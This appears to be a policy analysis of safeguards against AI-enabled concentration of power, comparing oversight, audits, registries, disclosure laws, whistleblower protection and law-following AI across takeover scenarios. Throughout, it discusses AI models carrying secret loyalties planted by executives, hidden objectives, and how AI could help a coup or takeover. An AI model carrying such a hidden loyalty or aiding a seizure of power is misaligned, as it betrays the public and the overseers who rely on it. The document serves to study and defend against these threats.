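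The most worrying assumption is that the government acts in good faith. Before rating a capability, raters had to ask whether a "good-faith government" that already held it would know to use it and agree to do so. That is reasonable for a pandemic, but not for the government-led scenario, where the executive holding the capability is the one seeking power. Suppose a legal power to cut off AI systems from their data centres passes the no-regret rule in all eight scenarios, but the executive is seeking power in four. Its true score is then no more than 50%, and in those four scenarios the executive could use it to shut down the systems that the legislature and the press rely on. The externalities score would not include this harm, because it measures the harm of using a capability as intended. The paper considers an outside adversary who studies the register for gaps in a country's defences,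 and concludes that such an adversary could have worked them out anyway. It doesn't consider an official who uses the register to find capabilities to misuse.

This objection is stronger for some capabilities than for others. The power to shut down models or seize computing hardware would be valuable to a would-be dictator. As a cheap first step, the pilot recommends agreeing in advance which institution leads the response to each kind of crisis. This gives an executive much less to abuse, provided the executive doesn't control that institution. In a power-concentration crisis, a court or a legislative committee might have to lead.

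The pilot also leaves out most of the loop that makes RDM useful. It has no model to run, doesn't search for the conditions in which a capability fails, and doesn't redesign anything. A search seems worthwhile because the pilot's scenarios differed about as much within a threat as between threats, which suggests that features such as intent and autonomy matter more to planning than the name of the threat. An analyst could check, for example, whether a capability's failures cluster in cases where AI acts by itself.

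### What a full study would need

A proper RDM study of safeguards against power concentration would need a model of how attempts to take or entrench power succeed or fail. No validated model exists, so analysts would have to write several simple ones that reflect different views. In one, a takeover might depend mainly on how many soldiers and officials AI has replaced. In another, it might depend on whether the AI systems that government buys have secret loyalties built in by a company. Analysts should have more confidence in a safeguard that works in both models than in one that works in only one of them.

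The study would also need a range for each uncertain factor, such as the speed of progress, the size of the leader's advantage, the spread of open models, the chance that auditors detect a secret loyalty, and officials' willingness to obey a court. Advisers who disagree could each supply one end of a range without having to settle on a midpoint. Eight factors with three settings each give 3⁸ = 6,561 futures, and testing four grants in all of them takes 26,244 runs, which a computer can easily handle.

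Simulation also takes people much less work. Rating all 65 of the pilot's capabilities in 28 scenarios means 1,820 combinations with five judgements each, or 9,100 judgements from a single rater. A simulation needs perhaps a few dozen relationships, and experts can spend their time arguing over those. They should still follow the pilot's advice to give reasons before scores and to have several people judge some of the same cases, so that disagreements about the facts aren't confused with different uses of the scale. But running more futures doesn't add evidence. If every model wrongly assumed that auditors can find secret loyalties, all 26,244 runs would share the mistake.

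Unlike a river, a power-seeking actor can change its route in response to safeguards, so the models should let the actor choose a route to power after seeing which safeguards are in place. The models should also include futures in which the holder of each new power abuses it. A grant to strengthen a government, for example, would be tested in futures where that government is the threat.

The measures used to judge safeguards need as much care as the model. Lempert and colleagues judged their policies by four sets of values because people disagreed about what a good century would look like. Here the results should show the chance of a lone dictator separately from the chance of rule by a few hundred people, since Hadshar found that people in the field differ over how much the second matters. The harm done by the safeguards should also have its own measure. People who fear companies, people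 who fear governments and people who fear a gradual loss of influence should all help set the standards before they see any results, because a change of standard can change the choice, as it did with the 14% and 33% thresholds.

A funder can do a small version of this now. The 24-future test of grant C fits in a spreadsheet, and asking applicants to list the conditions under which their project would fail takes little effort. Someone outside the project should then add to the list, since applicants have little reason to mention problems such as a captive supplier.

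## Which safeguards restrain one actor by strengthening another?

Risk shifting means lowering one actor's chance of seizing power by raising another's. A safeguard that does this can work as its designers hoped and still leave the world no safer. Risk shifting differs from the earlier problem of an opponent who switches routes, because the funder has helped someone else.

A safeguard that shifts risk can still be worth funding. In the four-grant example, oversight of AI companies (A) removes 10 points of risk in the company-led scenario and adds 4 in the government-led one. Leaving aside its 1 point in the gradual scenario, A lowers the total risk as long as the company-led scenario is more than 0.4 times as likely as the government-led one. If a more pessimistic analyst put the added risk at 12 points, the company-led scenario would have to be more than 1.2 times as likely. A funder therefore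 needs to know how much risk a safeguard adds for each point it removes, and the safeguard's design can change that ratio a lot.

### Government oversight of AI companies

Government oversight lets officials inspect AI companies and perhaps stop or direct their work. It helps when a company's leaders are the threat. Forethought recommends it partly because those leaders could hide how capable their internal systems are. *The Closing Window*, a 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that the companies will probably grow more powerful and lobby against restraint, and may use their own systems to sway the public. The paper reports that one AI company has apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

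Oversight does harm when the officials are the threat, which is 80,000 Hours' example of risk shifting. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes how this could happen. Voters keep a government's goals close to their own by voting out politicians who ignore them. If the people in power can use AI to pursue their own goals and voters cannot keep up, the government gains control at the public's expense. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems from different political settings, finds that those under executive control often escape formal oversight, particularly in security and military institutions. Those institutions are an obvious place to put new powers over advanced AI, so the powers might go to the part of government with the weakest checks.

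Oversight does more or less harm depending on which powers officials get. An official who can only see what a company has built can warn the legislature, but he may also learn which capabilities to demand for himself. If he can halt a release, he can also keep a useful system from his opponents. If he can direct a company's work, he has much of what he needs for a power grab. If the Pentagon had had the power to license models, it might have forced Anthropic to choose between giving up its ban on mass surveillance and losing its whole business.

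Rose Hadshar told Qureshi that she saw no robust answer to which side to trust if the trade-off proved unavoidable. She said that if people were asked whether they would rather have the US government or Google as dictator of the world, some would definitely choose the government and others would definitely choose Google. The first group thinks about representation and the stronger checks on governments, and the second about competence. A funder with no firm view can at least prefer proposals that let officials inspect companies over those that let officials direct them.

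### Audits and registries

Loyalty audits look safer than oversight because they only search for something that shouldn't be there. But auditors need deep access to search properly. Forethought would like them to see a model's internals and training data, and ideally the training code, its edit history and the logs. It cites an experiment in which teams with access to the training data identified a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

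Audits help when a company's leaders plant a secret loyalty in its AI systems, but their effect on a government takeover is harder to judge. Hadshar told Qureshi that audits might "weaken companies as a check on government power". A well-intentioned company could hide a loyalty in the systems it sells to the government, so that it could deactivate them if officials tried to use them to seize power. An auditor who found the loyalty would remove that protection.

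This is a real drawback, but protecting hidden switches seems a poor way to avoid it. A less scrupulous executive could use the same switch to stage a coup, and outsiders couldn't tell the two executives apart. A company can also restrain the government openly. Forethought proposes contracts that let each side veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. But the government can see an open veto and buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a head of state could acquire personally loyal military AI even with many competing suppliers, if the suppliers failed to coordinate against it. The veto therefore protects people only if most suppliers insist on it.

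Audit results could also help a president plan a coup. Forethought observes that a coup would be much less risky for someone who could reliably tell which AI systems would support it. A thorough audit of an army's robots might give that information to the president who ordered it. Sending the results to the legislature and the courts at the same time would warn the people best placed to object, though the president would still have the results.

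An integrity registry is a record that lets outsiders check whether anyone has tampered with a model. Forethought suggests computing a fingerprint of the model immediately after training and saving it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code derived from the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If somebody alters the weights later, a new fingerprint won't match the saved one. Longview Philanthropy is also interested in auditable logs of training data and processes, but warns that a state could misuse such mechanisms to control how companies train their models.

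A government could abuse a model registry to control what models learn, mostly by using the training logs. A hostile official can't learn from a fingerprint what a model was taught. A fingerprint also can't reveal a loyalty that an executive planted during training, because it is taken after the loyalty is in place. Training logs might reveal that loyalty, but a government could also use them to decide which lessons to forbid. If the law let companies run only registered models, a government that disliked a model's refusal to help with illegal surveillance could trace the refusal to its training data and withhold registration until the company removed that data. A registry would be much harder to abuse if it could record and compare models but had no power to approve them.

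### Project structure, security, release and computing capacity

Merging the leading AI projects into one national programme would end the race between Western companies, though perhaps not the race with China. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that a merger would also remove rivals able to expose misconduct, reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI, and tie the programme closely to the government. The paper judges that merging is probably bad on balance, but stresses how uncertain this is. A merger would clearly be bad if the executive wanted to seize power, but it might be good if one company already had a long lead and courts and legislators had a real say in the programme.

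Securing model weights has a similar double effect. It keeps a powerful model from foreign dictators and criminals, but it also preserves the owner's lead by preventing theft, which Forethought lists among the reasons the number of advanced developers might grow. Security therefore helps when the likely thief is the threat, but it can do more harm than good when the owner is the threat, unless it also stops the owner's executives from tampering with the model.

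Wide release narrows the gap between the leading developer and everyone else, which helps against either kind of takeover, but it may also help someone build a biological weapon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe. How widely to share access depends largely on the capability. Forethought would normally share strategic advice widely, but give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. It would keep weapons research out of public hands and have several government bodies oversee it.

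Building computing capacity in more democracies would help mainly against entrenchment. Longview wants allied democracies to share this capacity instead of concentrating it in one country, and to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. Forethought warns that coup leaders in the country with the most advanced AI might then take control of the rest of the world. That would be harder if several other countries could train and run comparable systems.

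The benefit depends on who owns the data centres. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses build into their own software. If the same three companies owned new data centres in five countries, control of the computing power would be just as concentrated. A company might become harder to restrain, because it could move work abroad when a court or regulator at home tried to stop it. Public ownership would avoid this, but a future strongman in the host country could seize the data centres. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on rebalancing power among institutions, supports public AI infrastructure so that governments and citizens needn't depend entirely on companies. A funder should therefore ask who could order each new data centre to shut down, as well as where it would be.

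### Threat models and other ways to backfire

A detailed threat model sets out, step by step, how somebody might seize power, which helps defenders find the easiest step to block. An applicant on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, is seeking $94,000 for nine months of this work. The applicant says that existing threat models are often too vague about mechanisms and pressures, and plans to estimate how likely each pathway is and look for defences against it. The applicant also admits that the results could provide "a plausible playbook for concentrating power", and promises to test drafts for possible misuse, consult trusted experts privately, redact anything too sensitive and restrict who sees it.

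The danger of publishing a plan depends on how much would-be rulers already know. Forethought suspects that many would be opportunists. Such a leader might consider a coup only after a highly capable AI system pointed out that it would serve his aims. A published plan could have the same effect, although a determined leader with strong AI would probably learn little from it.

Restricting distribution can shift risk. If only security agencies receive the full document, their officials learn how a takeover might work while legislators and journalists do not. It would be safer to include trusted readers from several branches of government and from outside it, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

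80,000 Hours warns that work across the field could backfire by giving power-seeking people ideas or galvanising opposition from those who stand to gain from concentrated power. It could also trigger a scramble, in which people try to seize power because they believe everyone else is about to. A scramble could raise the risk in every scenario at once, so balancing safeguards against companies with safeguards against governments would offer no protection. Suppose a publicity campaign removes 3 points of risk in each scenario but has a 20% chance of starting a scramble that adds 10. On average, the campaign reduces risk by 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 point. If the chance of a scramble were 30%, the average reduction would be zero.

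80,000 Hours suggests that people who lack good judgement about such risks, and have no one with good judgement to advise them, should probably work on something else. It advises others to use less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and to favour work that power-seekers would find hard to misuse. It considers audits and transparency measures harder to misuse than detailed threat models. The advice is sensible, but Hadshar's example shows that it doesn't rule out risk shifting, because an honest audit may remove a restraint on a power-seeking president even if it gives him no new tool.

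Longview asks applicants to identify the main ways their projects could do harm, including misuse of the results and effects on other extreme risks. The effects on other risks can be large. 80,000 Hours notes that concentrated control of AI might reduce competitive pressure to neglect safety and keep dangerous biological capabilities in fewer hands. A funder that considers only the risk of concentrated power could therefore support a measure that makes the world more dangerous overall. But measures against concentrated power often reduce other risks too. For example, an audit can uncover hidden goals that a model developed on its own as well as loyalties that somebody planted.

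### Designs that shift less risk

Auditors who answer to neither the company nor the executive could reduce the harm. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes independent bodies with subpoena power. It compares them to courts that review government decisions and to inspectors general, who investigate public agencies. Subpoena power would let them compel people to hand over evidence, which matters because a company that can choose what its auditors see can hide a planted loyalty. An auditor isn't very independent if the president can dismiss its head or the company can withhold its fee. The legislature could appoint the head for a fixed term, and a levy on all the large developers could pay for the work.

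The auditors also have to be competent. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) cites the criticism that governments can use human oversight to legitimise faulty algorithms when the overseers cannot do the job. An incompetent auditor who certified a secretly loyal model might make everyone less cautious. Forethought prefers independent outsiders, but suggests that if companies refuse them full access, internal teams could run deeper audits alongside more limited external ones. Auditors might also be able to query sensitive data through an AI system that cannot leak it.

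Governments can also divide oversight among their branches. Forethought wants companies to share sensitive information with executive officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts. For a national programme, it also wants oversight by courts and, ideally, allied nations, and suggests that senior appointments could require the legislature's approval. A president who wanted to misuse the programme would then have to deceive or recruit many more people.

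*From Democracies to Autocracies* finds that fragmented AI systems can also help entrench authoritarian practices, because they spread accountability among so many parties. Oversight could fail in the same way if each of four bodies assumed another was checking for secret loyalties. Giving all four the evidence but making one responsible for each check would avoid most of this confusion.

Governments that insist on a joint programme could still keep several developers. Qureshi reports that Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, to a new Manhattan Project. Under that model, an international body would govern the programme and give contracts to competing companies. A single project could instead let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, but Forethought doubts that this would be as reliable as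 real competition. Companies with rivals have to offer good access to survive, whereas a monopoly could reverse its policy once it was powerful enough.

The funder can also pair a check on companies with a check on the state. Hadshar compared the task to framing the US Constitution, where each new check creates a need for another until the system seems balanced.

### A worked pairing

Suppose the funder can now afford two of the four grants and considers oversight of AI companies (A) together with limits on government use of AI (B). It thinks the company-led and government-led scenarios are each 40% likely and the gradual one 20%. The payoffs are again invented:

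| Grants | Company-led | Government-led | Gradual | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 | −4 | 1 | 2.6 |
| B alone | −1 | 9 | 1 | 3.4 |
| A and B, if their effects simply add | 9 | 5 | 2 | 6.0 |
| A and B, if they complement each other | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7.6 |
| A and B, if they partly cancel | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| C and D, if their effects simply add | 8 | 7 | 5 | 7.0 |

A and B complement each other if B's limits on government also bind the officials who oversee companies under A. Suppose those limits reduce the harm from oversight in the government-led scenario from 4 points to 1. The pair is then worth 9 − 1 = 8 points there. B has a small weakness, because restraining the government gives company leaders slightly more freedom, but oversight could correct this. The pair would then keep all 10 points in the company-led scenario.

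They work against each other if the law exempts the wrong agencies. Suppose the limits exempt national-security agencies but stop civilian inspectors from using the strongest AI. The inspectors can no longer keep up with the companies, so the benefit of oversight falls from 10 points to 4, and B's 1 point of harm reduces the pair's net benefit to 3. In the government-led scenario, the exemption cuts the benefit of the limits from 9 points to 3. The executive's oversight powers still do 4 points of harm, so the pair does 1 point of net harm. The two grants together have an expected value of 1.2, which is lower than either has alone.

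It may be better to fund two safeguards that shift little risk than two that shift a lot of it in opposite directions. In the last row of the table, AI tools (C) and whistleblower protection (D) have a higher expected value than A and B for the same money, unless A and B complement each other.

Timing matters too. Suppose oversight is certain to become law, but the limits on government have only a probability s of following. Taking the complementary case, the payoff in the government-led scenario is:

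*8s − 4(1 − s) = 12s − 4*

This is positive only if s is above one third. Over all three scenarios, the expected value is 2.6 + 5s, so A and B beat C and D only if the limits have more than an 88% chance of passing. Legislators could reduce this problem by putting both measures in one law, or by making the oversight powers expire on a set date unless the limits were in force by then. *The Digital Gorilla* suggests similar sunset clauses for decision-making authority that institutions give to AI systems.

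Pairing also depends on companies and the state checking each other. *AI and Human Oversight* cites analyses of a growing alignment between political and corporate elites, and raises the question of who should then be responsible for oversight. In the Apex story, officials and executives sit on the same council. Such a council could leave both safeguards in place and enforce neither. A funder that thinks such an alliance is likely should assume that A and B would achieve very little, and should prioritize people outside it, such as judges, opposition legislators, journalists and developers in other democracies.

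## Which safeguards help in most scenarios?

A safeguard that limits either companies or the state can leave the other more powerful. The usefulness of other safeguards depends less on which of the two is more dangerous, because they mainly strengthen legislators, judges, employees, journalists and voters.

### Three tests

A robust safeguard helps in most scenarios, does no serious harm in any, and is hard for a power-seeking actor to remove. A funder can turn each part into a test:

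- **Breadth:** the safeguard removes a worthwhile amount of risk, say 2 points, in at least two of the three transition scenarios.
- **Harm:** its payoff never falls below a limit that the funder fixed in advance, say −2.
- **Durability:** it still works when somebody powerful wants it gone.

Among the four grants in the original table, AI tools for legislatures, courts and the press (C) and whistleblower protection with disclosure (D) pass both tests. Oversight of AI companies (A) fails the harm test because of its −4. Limits on government (B) fail the breadth test because they achieve much in only one scenario.

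The table didn't cover durability. If r is the chance that somebody removes the safeguard before it is needed:

*payoff after removal = (1 − r) × payoff*

Suppose a president bent on taking power would have a 75% chance of cutting off the legislature's AI tools, but only a 50% chance of getting a whistleblower law repealed. In the government-led scenario, C then falls from 4 points to 1 and D from 3 to 1.5, so D now ranks above C. The funder shouldn't estimate r from how often legislatures repeal laws in ordinary times, because the safeguard matters only when someone has a strong reason to attack it. The formula also assumes that a removed safeguard does nothing, but an inspectorate full of loyalists may be worse than none because people still trust it.

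Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but thinks there are some, such as government oversight, that no one person could remove. This argument is more convincing for a company's chief executive than for a president. Forethought also expects safeguards to last longer if they add little delay, because people under pressure drop whatever slows them down.

### Public disclosure

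Disclosure lets outsiders notice a threat while they can still act. Forethought wants developers to disclose the capabilities of systems they use only internally and the rules they trained each model to follow. Those rules might show, for example, that a military model puts the president's orders above the law. Where full publication would help attackers, the public would get a redacted version, but employees, officials, legislators and auditors would still get the full one.

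The California Legislature made part of this compulsory with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

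The law does less against power concentration than this suggests. It defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. If a chief executive quietly used an obedient model to take over a government, that might fall outside this definition. Companies have to describe a model's intended uses, but needn't publish the rules they trained it to follow. A company-led takeover would probably begin with internal use, but the public never sees the summaries of internal-use risks that companies send to the state's emergency services office every three months.

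The law is even weaker against the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the government's lawful activity, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

Earlier drafts were stricter. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments made the internal risk assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the heaviest duties. A version described by the California State Assembly also required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

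New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (the RAISE Act and SB 315, respectively). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national-security purposes, which leaves much the same gap as in California's law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed separate duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

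Disclosure achieves little if nobody can act on it. In the Apex story, the merger was public knowledge and still went ahead. The public needed a government able to withstand the companies, and advisers that didn't work for them.

### Have disclosure laws proved durable?

State AI laws have faced attempts to override them since 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, an executive order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws.

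States have sometimes given way before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. A Utah bill would have required safety plans and incident reports and let whistleblowers sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

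Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an attempt in Congress that June to override state AI laws for three years. In July, the two representatives behind it introduced the FRONTIER Act. This bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, areas that include much of what SB 53 covers. In November one of the two, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Congress had still passed no comprehensive law by early December.

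None of this shows that anyone is trying to seize power. The head of a technology trade group reasonably complained to the panel Keith covered that differing state rules are costly, particularly for small businesses. But a president who wanted to hide something could use the same methods. So far, these methods have worked better against bills and isolated states than against SB 53, which only a court or Congress could override.

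### Whistleblower protection

Employees may know about a plot long before any outsider, and legal protections for whistleblowers aim to make it less dangerous for them to report it. Daniel Ellsberg was prosecuted after he gave newspapers a secret government history of the Vietnam War in 1971. A judge dismissed the case two years later because of government misconduct.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who manage critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share each report with directors every quarter, but not with any director the report accuses. Luskin (2025) welcomed the channel and the requirement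 that developers tell employees about their rights.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, identifies several weaknesses in the law. Contractors get no protection, although companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A crime, however large, doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if a human directs the model to commit it. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though the employee can also sue. The attorney general, who receives the reports, has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken a law.

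An engineer who discovered that the chief executive had planted a secret loyalty in a model might therefore struggle to report it as a catastrophic risk, but may be able to report it as a violation of SB 53. All employees can report such violations, including a large developer's failure to follow its own framework. The framework must cover unauthorised changes to unreleased models by insiders. If it said that no one person could approve changes to these models, a chief executive who acted alone would be breaking the law. A funder could press companies to adopt that wording without waiting for a legislature.

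Whistleblowing also becomes less likely as AI replaces staff. If n people know about a plot and each has an independent chance q of reporting it:

*chance that someone reports = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

If 100 people each independently have a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 10 people, it is 18%. Legal protection would have to raise each of those ten people's chance of speaking up about ninefold to restore the 87%. Forethought suggests having AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup, but a leader who controls a model's training can leave out this behavior.

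In the gradual scenario, there may be no wrongdoing to report, so the original table's score of 3 points for whistleblower protection and disclosure looks too high. If the true score is below 2, maximin favours C over D.

### Strong AI for legislatures, courts and auditors

A legislature without AI may be unable to check a government or a company that has it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that governments will have to use AI to keep up with companies, but she wants legislators and judges to have excellent systems too, so that the executive isn't the only branch with them. Forethought would also give auditors access to systems that can do AI research, because someone with exclusive use of such a system could build AI with loyalties too sophisticated for anyone else to detect.

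The US Congress has tried building its own expertise before. It created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974, during a conflict with President Nixon over spending, and no longer had to rely on the president's figures. That office still exists. Congress also founded an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, but a new majority closed it in 1995 by cutting off its funding. Both offices gave legislators independent advice, so that evidently isn't enough to keep an office funded.

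Current law offers little of this access. SB 53 provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant mainly for research, but even the planning depends on funding from the legislature.

The test of C in 24 futures showed that this safeguard can fail if the supplier is captive or the executive ignores the courts. Better AI can help a judge recognise an unlawful order quickly, but somebody still has to enforce the ruling. Grants should therefore pay for legal commitments that the executive can't cancel alone, as well as for models that the institutions run themselves.

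### AI tools for citizens and journalists

Hadshar would tentatively put epistemic measures first, which help people understand events and respond to them. She told 80,000 Hours that they help against power grabs, economic concentration and several other problems with AI. She is more confident in this general aim than in any particular tool, and she doubts that defences designed today would fit a power grab that came after a long upheaval, perhaps from a kind of organisation that doesn't exist yet.

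*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (rosehadshar, 2026) adds that control of information has mattered historically in both coups and the gradual weakening of democracies. During Spain's attempted coup of February 1981, for example, officers who might have joined were waiting to see what others would do. When the king condemned the coup on television, they all learned at once that it lacked his support, and it collapsed within a day.

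Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes tools that would add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet. Longview Philanthropy imagines a balanced, expert-level research team for every journalist, judge and legislative staffer, and warns that the market may not supply one.

Trials of related tools have had mixed results:

- **Correcting false beliefs.** Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, asked about 2,000 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.
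- **Fact-checking.** DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment*, tested an AI that correctly identified most false headlines. It made readers no better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, and when it wrongly called a true headline false, they believed the headline less.
- **Forecasting.** In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues found that AI assistants improved people's forecasts by about a quarter. An assistant designed to give overconfident advice also helped.
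- **Deliberation.** Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, found that participants usually preferred an AI's summary of their group's position to a human mediator's.

These results support Hadshar's view that such tools can work, but in every trial the researchers wanted the participants to think well, and the company behind a real tool might not. A chatbot that can persuade people to give up a conspiracy theory could probably also persuade them to trust Apex.

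In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar answers partly that some users matter more than others. Journalists and the Supreme Court may check power more effectively than the public as a whole, and a funder can test tools for them far more thoroughly than it can vet everything the public uses. She expects these users to need AI anyway to keep up with events.

She also acknowledges that a coordination tool can help people plan a coup. The risk depends on the tool's design, because plotters need a few people to cooperate in secret, while resistance usually needs many people to see that others will join them. A public platform for finding agreement should therefore help the resistance more, but a private assistant that identifies sympathetic officers would help the plotters.

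Epistemic measures may also help less if AI advances very fast. Hadshar thinks epistemic influence may matter less in that case, because there would be little time to accumulate power that way. Better public understanding might also come too late to stop an abrupt company takeover. Epistemic measures are broad, as she says, but a funder also needs to know how much they reduce risk. A tool that removes half a point of risk in every scenario would still fail the breadth test above.

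### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them, unlike "AI henchmen", which would break the law for whoever they served. Hadshar calls designing AI this way a robust policy for government AI but doubts that it will happen without a specific effort. If it worked, an army of robots would refuse an illegal order to arrest the legislature, as many human soldiers might.

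Longview points out that an order's legality is often unclear when it is given. A president's lawyers may have approved an action that the courts would later reject. If the model relies on the lawyers' opinion, it offers little protection against the president. If it predicts what judges will decide, whoever trains it gains a good deal of influence over the government.

The law may also change. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, after the arrest of many opposition members. The Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. AI systems that followed the law would have obstructed some of what the Nazis did before the vote and obeyed the new laws afterwards. Such systems still have some value, because a would-be dictator would have to change the law publicly before using them, which gives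 opponents a warning and some time to respond.

A company can add its own rule that its models must refuse to help anyone seize power, even by legal means. This covers some cases the law misses, but models may struggle to apply it. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying and may seem suspicious only when many conversations are viewed together.

Law-following fails in the company-led scenario if the chief executive has planted a secret loyalty in the model, since the model could obey the law until that loyalty required breaking it. It does almost nothing in the gradual scenario, where firms can legally replace workers and lobby politicians. Whether it lasts depends on who can retrain the model. For example, an executive branch that holds the weights of its military AI systems could train the behaviour out of them.

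### Buying from several suppliers

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several companies, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems can't give anyone control of the whole force. Suppose that each supplier's robots independently have a 10% chance of having a secret loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that the entire army is compromised. With three, the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8%, but the chance that at least one is rises to 27%.

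Buying robots from several suppliers makes the country safer only if the loyal robots would stop the disloyal ones. But a small force can win if the rest stand aside. If a third of the robots were enough to seize power, splitting the order equally among three suppliers would nearly triple the risk, because disloyal robots from any one of them could succeed. The benefit also shrinks if the companies all build on the same model, because their robots could share a hidden loyalty.

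Having several suppliers can also help a president who wants obedient AI, as the Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI suggests. Common limits, written into law or every supplier's contract, would prevent a president from switching suppliers to avoid restrictions. Without such limits, buying from several companies protects mainly against abuse of power by the companies themselves. The executive can also easily stop buying from several companies, since it usually awards the contracts.

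### Monitoring dealings between companies and governments

Longview wants independent analysts to track the relationships between governments and AI developers, especially where one side pressures the other or both want an agreement kept secret. The analysts would also watch how government departments use AI and how companies change their internal policies. Much of this work would be reading contracts, court filings and other public documents.

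Outside scrutiny is useful when officials and executives are allied and so no longer check each other, because it doesn't depend on either side's cooperation. Legislators can strengthen it with subpoenas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House. Congressional scrutiny may last only while different parties control Congress and the presidency, so funders have reason to support analysts who would continue after the next election.

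Monitoring fails when a deal is secret and everyone involved is content with it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public because the company refused and went to court. By contrast, outsiders learned the details of PRISM, a US surveillance programme that collected data from large internet companies, only when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013. Snowden worked for a contractor, and SB 53 does not protect contractors' workers.

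### Seven safeguards in three scenarios

None of the seven safeguards passes every test comfortably. Independent monitoring comes closest, along with access for legislatures, courts and auditors. Monitoring is harder to remove, but access probably has larger benefits. Disclosure laws would come as close if they covered government use of AI. Buying from several suppliers is the least robust safeguard because it could increase the risk in both takeover scenarios.

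Entries marked J in the table rest on judgement alone. The others have at least some support from a law, a trial or a historical case, but no one has measured their effect on the risk of concentrated power.

| Safeguard | Company-led | Government-led | Gradual | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Helps: SB 53 makes developers report risks, though internal ones stay confidential | Neutral under current law: California and the EU exempt key government uses | Helps (J): shows how far AI is replacing people | Medium: SB 53 has survived, but other states have retreated |
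| Whistleblower protection | Helps: SB 53 protects some reports, while enough staff remain to make them | Helps: officials have exposed government secrets, but need their own legal protection | Neutral (J): there may be no wrongdoing to report | Medium (J): repeal takes time, but automation weakens it without repeal |
| Strong AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | Helps (J): auditors can look for more sophisticated loyalties | Helps: the Congressional Budget Office shows the value of independent analysis | Helps (J): legislators can understand the change and respond | Medium: depends on funding and an independent supplier |
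| AI tools for citizens and journalists | Unknown: the company may supply the tools or move too fast | Helps: shared information helped to defeat the 1981 coup in Spain | Helps (J): trials suggest better forecasting and deliberation, but not yet more influence | High if many people run their own copies (J) |
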